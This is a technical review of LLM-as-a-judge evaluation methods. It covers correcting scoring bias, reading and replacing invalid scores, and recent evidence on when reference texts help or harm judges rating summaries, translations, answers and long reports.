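An expected score still reflects any preference the model has for certain numbers. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured these preferences by asking five small models for a random number within the scale's range. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 7B favored the highest numbers, Gemma 2 9B favored both ends, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral 7B often chose 1.

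The correction lowers the probability of any score that the model gives too often when asked for a random number. If $r(s)$ is the probability of score $s$ in that test and $u$ is the share it would have if all scores were equally likely, the corrected probability is

$$\tilde{p}(s) \propto p(s)\left(\frac{u}{r(s)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and the results are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model asked for a random number from 1 to 5 says 4 with probability 0.4, twice the even share of 0.2, and says 3 and 5 with probability 0.2 each. With $\lambda = 1$, Story A's probability for four stars halves from 0.5 to 0.25 before rescaling. The final probabilities are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 for three, four and five stars. The expected score rises from 4.3 to 4.4, and the most likely rating changes from four stars to five.

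On SummEval's coherence scores, the correction raised the five models' average Spearman correlation from 0.344 to 0.350. The average rose to 0.380 when the researchers put the grading instructions before the request for a random number. Gemma's correlation rose from 0.316 to 0.388, while Mistral's fell from 0.456 to 0.454. An older method, which measures the preference with an empty input such as "N/A", reached 0.368.

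The correction helped little on HelpSteer2, where it raised the average from 0.130 to 0.138 with the grading instructions and to 0.144 without them. Most models gave nearly every answer a 3 on the 0 to 4 scale but seldom chose 3 as a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely.

The researchers chose $\lambda$ using a fifth of the human-scored texts in SummEval and HelpSteer2. A researcher without human scores would have to guess it. When they allowed values up to 10 instead of 1, the average on SummEval fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the best $\lambda$ for one set of texts was often wrong for the rest.

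### Reading answers and replacing invalid ones

Before any of this analysis, a program has to find the score in the judge's answer. Kocmi and Federmann took the first number when the model added an explanation. This works for "85, because the meaning is clear" but would turn "On a scale from 1 to 5, I give it 4" into a 1. Their star prompt also produced words, symbols and translated ratings, which needed extra rules. None of the other prompts produced translated answers in their tests.

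The number of invalid answers, which the researchers replaced by asking again, depended on the model and the prompt. With a reference, Davinci-002 gave 7 invalid answers to the DA prompt, 135 to the star prompt, and 4,827 to the SQM prompt, or 4.5% of its answers. GPT-4 gave none in the conditions they recorded. Asking again at a higher temperature makes the result slightly random, but there were so few invalid answers that this hardly affects the averages.

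Other replacements can distort correlations more. Wang, Zhang and Choi gave unreadable answers the lowest score, 1. Suppose a judge's readable scores average 7 on a nine-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, and 2% of its answers are unreadable for reasons unrelated to quality. Replacing those with 1 multiplies the Pearson correlation with human scores by 0.75, so a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.38. Replacing them with the average score, as Leiter and Eger did, multiplies it by 0.99. The low scores affect rank correlations much less, because an extreme value can only move a text to the bottom of the order.

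With open models, Wang, Zhang and Choi avoided most errors in reading scores by starting the judge's answer with words such as "Rating A:", so that the next token was the score. A researcher who then looks only at the probabilities of valid scores will always get a number, even if the model was about to refuse or write something else. Recording the total probability of the valid scores before rescaling shows when this happens. If the total is only 0.03, the expected score is based on just 3% of the model's probability for the next token, and the text probably needs a new prompt or a human grader.

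## Tests that supply or withhold a reference text

A reference text can show a judge what a correct output contains. A weak model may be unable to check the year in an answer about a medieval treaty, but if the prompt includes the right year, it only has to compare the two. However, the reference is often just one of many good outputs, and the judge may mark down equally good ones because they differ from it.

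Which effect is larger depends on how well similarity to the reference predicts human scores. Suppose a judge's reference-free scores correlate with human scores at $r_J$, similarity to the reference correlates with human scores at $r_S$, and the two correlate with each other at $c$. If the judge gives similarity a weight of $w$ once it has the reference, and both quantities have the same spread, its new correlation with human scores is

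$$r = \frac{(1-w)\,r_J + w\,r_S}{\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + w^2 + 2w(1-w)c}}$$

With $r_J = 0.45$, $c = 0.2$ and equal weights, the correlation rises to 0.61 if $r_S$ is 0.5 but falls to 0.36 if $r_S$ is 0.1. The reference makes no difference when $r_S$ is about 0.25. If the judge gives similarity a weight of only 0.2, the correlation falls only to 0.44 when $r_S$ is 0.1.

Only experiments in which the judge rates texts give direct evidence about this correlation. In most recent experiments, the judge instead marks errors or picks the better of two texts, and those results don't necessarily apply to ratings. For example, if a reference makes a judge lower every rating by the same amount, the judge will wrongly reject more good texts, but its ratings will correlate with human scores just as well as before.

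### Finding errors in news summaries

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested error detection on FRANK, a collection of machine-written news summaries in which people labeled each sentence as factually right or wrong. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the errors in each of 310 summaries three times, and an error counted if it appeared in any of the three lists. The researchers compared these lists with people's labels for 632 sentences, about half of which were marked wrong.

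Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it does not flag. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| What the judge sees besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy | Separation ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.63 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.65 |
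| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 1.51 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.96 |

Giving the judge only the reference worked no better than giving it neither text. Giving it only the article raised the share of its flags that were justified from 54% to 74%. Adding the reference to the article gave worse results than the article alone, because the judge then flagged more than twice as many correct sentences, and the share of justified flags fell to 58%.

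The last column, which is not in the paper, shows whether the judge only became harsher or also became worse at telling right from wrong. If the judge's suspicion of a sentence follows a bell curve, with the same spread for wrong and correct sentences, then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{wrong flagged}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{correct flagged})$$

is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A judge that only becomes harsher keeps the same $d'$. This is roughly what happened when the reference was the only addition. With the article present, the reference reduced $d'$ from 1.51 to 0.96, so the judge really did separate the sentences less well.

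With equal numbers of wrong and correct sentences, a graded suspicion score would correlate with the labels at $d'/\sqrt{d'^2+4}$, which is about 0.60 with the article alone and 0.43 with both texts. These are estimates, since the judge in this experiment gave no ratings.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of acceptable summaries. If a summary contains a true sentence about something the reference omits, the judge finds no support for it in the reference and reports an error. The prompts differed only in the block of supplied material, so the judge presumably had no warning that other summaries could be just as good.

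This doesn't explain why the judge made the same mistake when it could check the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one, so the judge relies mainly on the reference. They did not test this interpretation separately.

The result held up in two more runs, with balanced accuracies of 0.551 and 0.555 for the reference alone and 0.619 and 0.627 for both texts. A small language model matched complaints to sentences. A second model was stricter, but by about the same amount with and without the article, so the matching probably didn't create the gap. The experiment covers only one judge and one collection of summaries.

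In the 2023 tests on summaries, ChatGPT always had the article. Adding a reference also usually lowered its agreement with human annotators, though by much less than the drop estimated here.

### Questions with one right answer

Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on HaluEval, which pairs a correct answer to each question with a made-up one. On 500 pairs, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 with a passage of background knowledge added, and 0.919 with the reference answer in place of the passage. Adding the reference to the passage raised balanced accuracy by 0.051, to about 0.903, slightly lower than with the reference alone.

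They call part of this gain mechanical because the correct answers repeat the reference, so the judge can accept them by matching words alone. The judge wrongly flagged 4.4% of correct answers when given the reference and about 15% when given the passage. The made-up answers are a fairer test, and the judge caught only slightly more of them with the reference (88.2%) than with the passage (85.0%).

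Balanced accuracy was 0.067 higher with the reference than with the passage. False alarms fell by 10.2 percentage points and the share of made-up answers caught rose by 3.2 points. Each change contributed half its size to the gain, or 0.051 and 0.016 respectively. About three-quarters of the gain is therefore mechanical, because it comes from correct answers that match the reference.

The gap between 0.645 and 0.919 also looks large because 0.645 is unusually low. When the researchers showed the judge only the answer, without the question, balanced accuracy rose to 0.790. They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to answer it independently and then mark down anything different. The two prompts were also worded differently, so the question may not be the only cause.

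Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. Their two data sets also differ in other ways, including text length and type of error, so the results support this rule but don't establish that the number of acceptable answers causes the difference.

### Reports, surveys and long chains of reasoning

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested references on texts that average more than 9,000 tokens. The references varied by task and included answers, expert-written reports and other evidence. The table gives the share of judgments that matched the experts', averaged over seven judges: Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1. A tie counts as a match only if the experts also tied the texts.

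| Task | Judge's answer | No reference | With reference | Judges that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the final answer of a chain of reasoning | Right or wrong | 0.545 | 0.812 | 7 of 7 |
| Research reports, DeepResearch Bench | Rating | 0.534 | 0.620 | 6 of 7 |
| Research reports, RealDeepResearch | Rating | 0.413 | 0.416 | 4 of 7 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | Ranking | 0.531 | 0.616 | 6 of 7 |
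| Content of scientific surveys | Ranking | 0.563 | 0.540 | 3 of 7 |
| Insight of medical reviews | Choice between two | 0.513 | 0.493 | 3 of 7 |

The largest gain by far is on the task with one right answer, as Kumar and colleagues' rule predicts. Even GPT-5.2, the best judge on that task without a reference, improved from 0.709 to 0.823 when given one. Results on open-ended texts are mixed, and the loss on medical reviews and survey content is small.

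The two rows with ratings are the most relevant to DA and star prompts. Both concern research reports, but a reference clearly helped on one collection and made almost no difference on the other. The RealDeepResearch average combines large gains and losses. A reference raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 0.355 to 0.509 but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 0.354 to 0.244. Chen and colleagues did not supply references for creative writing, where many outputs can be equally good.

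### Translation ratings at WMT25

In a larger test of ratings, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic graders with human scores for 16 language pairs, 14 of which had a reference translation. For most pairs, the annotators marked errors in each translation and then rated it on a slider from 0 to 100.

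The judge TASER took part in two versions, one with references and one without, both using OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The table compares them with other graders on the 14 pairs with references. For whole systems, the measure is soft pairwise accuracy, which checks whether the grader and the annotators are similarly confident that one system beats another. For single segments, the measure is pairwise accuracy with calibrated ties.

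| Grader | Uses a reference | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity in meaning) | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (shared strings of letters) | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Sentinel-cand | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |

TASER's reference-based version led by 0.050 on single segments but only 0.013 on whole systems. The reference may not explain all of this lead, because the same version also led by 0.035 on segments and 0.028 on systems for English to Italian and English to Maasai, which had no references. Something else must have contributed there, such as differences in the instructions or chance variation between runs.

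Subtracting the lead without references from the lead with references leaves 0.015 for segments and −0.015 for systems. This correction is rough because Italian and Maasai may not be typical of the other languages, but it suggests that the reference itself contributed much less than 0.050.

Results from MetricX-25, a grader trained on human scores, give some further support for supplying a reference. Its reference-based version scored 0.539 on segments and 0.727 on systems, compared with 0.524 and 0.681 for its reference-free version.

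The strongest evidence for the paper's subtitle, "References Still Help", comes from simple graders. On single segments, the reference-based metrics YiSi-1 and chrF beat every language-model judge, although chrF only compares strings of letters. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse there than Sentinel-cand, a control that sees neither the source nor the reference. But GPT-4.1 ranked whole systems better than any other grader, without a reference.

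Lavie and colleagues call the simple graders' success surprising and say it needs more analysis. The organizers had chosen unusually difficult source texts, often whole paragraphs, and added several languages with little training data. A reference may be more useful for this material than in the 2022 contest, where GPT-4's average agreement on segments was slightly higher without one.

### Ratings from one to five

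*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a star prompt. Judges rated answers to instructions from 1 to 5, with and without a reference. A judge was correct if it gave the higher rating to the answer that people preferred. On five test sets, the average accuracy of 11 open models rose from 67.8% without a reference to 73.6% with one. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the average rose from 80.0% to 81.7%.

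The judge gives ratings here, but the measure is accuracy on pairs of answers, not correlation with human ratings. If ties count as errors, part of the gain from a reference could come from fewer ties. Suppose a judge ties 25% of pairs and is right on 90% of the rest, so its accuracy is 67.5%. If a reference reduces ties to 18% and the judge is still right on 90% of the rest, its accuracy rises to 73.8%. A correlation such as tau-b would change less.

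GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 improved less, and less consistently. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.9% on HREF, a set of everyday writing and question-answering tasks, but fell from 90.5% to 89.5% on LLMBar-Natural, which has only 100 pairs.

### Choosing between two texts

Shi and colleagues mainly studied judges that see two answers at once and choose the better one. They tested several prompts with references that GPT-4o had written. Earlier studies of reference-guided judges, including Krumdick and colleagues' *No Free Labels* (2025), covered fewer tasks and judges, according to Shi and colleagues. These are average accuracies for the 11 open models:

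| Prompt family | No reference | With reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, an existing prompt | 72.3% | 74.0% | 1.7 |
| HREF, an existing prompt | 72.5% | 74.8% | 2.3 |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt | 73.7% | 79.1% | 5.4 |

The existing prompts include the reference but give little guidance on how to use it. Shi and colleagues' prompt, RefEval, instructs the judge to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each answer matches it. The gain from the reference was more than twice as large with these instructions. Wang and colleagues' 2023 DA and star prompts also add the reference without any explanation, so their results may understate how much a reference can help when the prompt explains how to use it.

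RefEval also tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference. Accuracy on InstruSum, a set of summaries, rose from 71.0% to 74.5%, even though this instruction resembles the behavior that caused trouble on FRANK. Unlike FRANK, InstruSum gives specific instructions for each summary, such as its length or focus, which leaves fewer acceptable outputs. Its judge also compares two summaries, so if both differ from the reference to the same degree, the penalty doesn't change the choice. When a judge checks or rates one summary at a time, the penalty remains.

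Weak judges usually gained the most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%, the only drop among the 11 judges. An answer written by GPT-4o can give a small model knowledge that a strong model may mostly have already.

The reference also made the judges agree with one another more often, on 81.4% of choices instead of 76.6%. They could be sharing a better standard or copying the same mistakes, but higher accuracy alone would also increase agreement. If two judges are each right with probability $a$ and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which rises from 61.2% at an accuracy of 73.7% to 66.9% at 79.1%. The observed increase of 4.8 points is slightly smaller than the predicted 5.7, so higher accuracy is enough to explain it.

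Adding more references barely improved the judges' accuracy. Shi and colleagues had the judges make a separate choice with each reference and then took a majority vote. Average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The references all came from strong models, which may have written similar answers. BERTScore gained far more from extra references on SummEval, but it scores a text only by comparing it with references.

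### Who writes the reference

A reference from a stronger model gives a judge both an answer to compare against and the benefit of the stronger model's knowledge. Two results from Shi and colleagues separate these benefits. With the same LLMBar prompt, the 11 judges reached 73.3% when each wrote its own reference and 74.0% when they used GPT-4o's. The baseline without a reference was 72.3%, so more than half of the small gain came from having the judge write an answer first. GPT-4o also improved slightly, from 86.8% to 87.6%, with its own references and the RefEval prompt.

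The quality of the model that writes the references also had a fairly small effect with RefEval. These are average accuracies on four of the test sets:

| Author of the reference | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Qwen2.5-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| No reference | 83.2% | 71.0% |

References written by the small Tulu model were hardly better than no reference when Llama was the judge, but almost as good as GPT-4o's when Qwen was. The RefEval prompt describes every reference as factually correct, whoever wrote it, so a weak model's references could in principle make the judge less accurate, but average accuracy didn't fall for either judge.

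To test human-edited references, an expert on the research team rewrote some of GPT-4o's references for LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which the worse answer has attractive features such as an engaging tone. The expert saw the instruction but not the answers the judge would compare. With the edited references, RefEval's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 86.7% to 88.6% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy rose by similar amounts for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

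The choice of references weakens this result. The researchers edited only 23, all from pairs that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so any changed verdict could only raise its accuracy. The gain of 1.6 points amounts to about five pairs. A fairer test would also include edited references for pairs that GPT-4o had judged correctly, to see how many of those verdicts become wrong.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied references that judges write themselves. Eleven models answered questions and then decided whether other models' answers were right. The study measured the correlation between a judge answering a question correctly and correctly judging another model's answer to it. This correlation rose by an average of 0.35 when the judge used its own answer as a reference. The figure doesn't measure judging accuracy or agreement with human scores.

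A simple case shows what the stronger link means. Suppose a judge answers a share $g$ of questions correctly, accepts only answers that match its own, and grades a model that is right on a share $a$ of questions. If the two models' errors are unrelated and their wrong answers never match, the judge's verdicts are right with probability

$$g + (1-g)(1-a)$$

When $a$ is 0.6, a judge that answers 80% of questions correctly would be right on 88% of its verdicts. A judge that answers only half correctly would be right on 70%, because it rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong. Self-written references therefore make a judge's accuracy easier to predict from its ability to answer, but they can't supply knowledge it lacks.

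Lin and colleagues also found that judges without a reference were too generous. On average, each judge marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers correct than really were. Kumar and colleagues' judge, by contrast, rejected 54% of correct answers on HaluEval when it saw only the question and answer. A reference may therefore have to correct leniency in one setting and harshness in another.

### Poor references

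A human-written reference can be worse than the text it is used to grade. At WMT25, annotators also scored the reference translations. The reference ranked first alone in five language pairs, but in English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German it ranked around the middle, behind several machine translations. A grader that rewards closeness to such a reference will penalize better translations for differing from it.

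Lavie and colleagues compared each grader's system-level agreement in the two groups of languages. In the group with poor references, agreement was lower by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU. It was higher for several reference-free language-model judges, including Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 0.199. The reference-based version of TASER is not among the ten graders with the largest drops, so its agreement fell by no more than about 0.03, if at all. It also uses the source text, which may have made it less sensitive to poor references.

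The two groups also contain different languages. References tend to rank lower where machine translation is good, and judges may know those languages better. This could explain why the reference-free judges improved even though they never saw the references. The simple graders' losses are more striking because they occurred in languages where other graders did better.

Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for errors in answers based on retrieved passages, giving it no source document, the right one, or one from an unrelated item. With no document, the judge found 61% of the real errors and made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer. With the unrelated document, it found 76% but made 20.9 false complaints. With the right document, it found 92% and made 7.5. These documents were sources rather than references, but the result shows that a judge can treat an irrelevant text as evidence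 against the answer it is grading.

### References and the spread of ratings

A reference might also affect how much of the scale a judge uses. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested ratings from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10 without a reference. The ratings clustered near the top, with many ties. On the ten-point scale, answers that people had chosen often scored above 8, and those they had rejected scored only slightly lower. The paper's explanation is that most answers look good in isolation, so the judge gives high ratings by default.

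If that is right, a reference should spread the scores out by giving the judge something to compare each output with. GPT-4's DA scores for translations fit this idea, since they tied less often when it had a reference. But the wider spread did not improve GPT-4's agreement with annotators on single segments. Some of the added differences in score probably reflected distance from the reference rather than quality.

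If star ratings already tie more often than DA scores, less bunching would help a star prompt more, which could explain why references helped stars more in most of the 2023 comparisons. The newer experiments don't test this explanation, because Shi and colleagues varied the reference on a single five-point scale, while *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* varied the scale without a reference.
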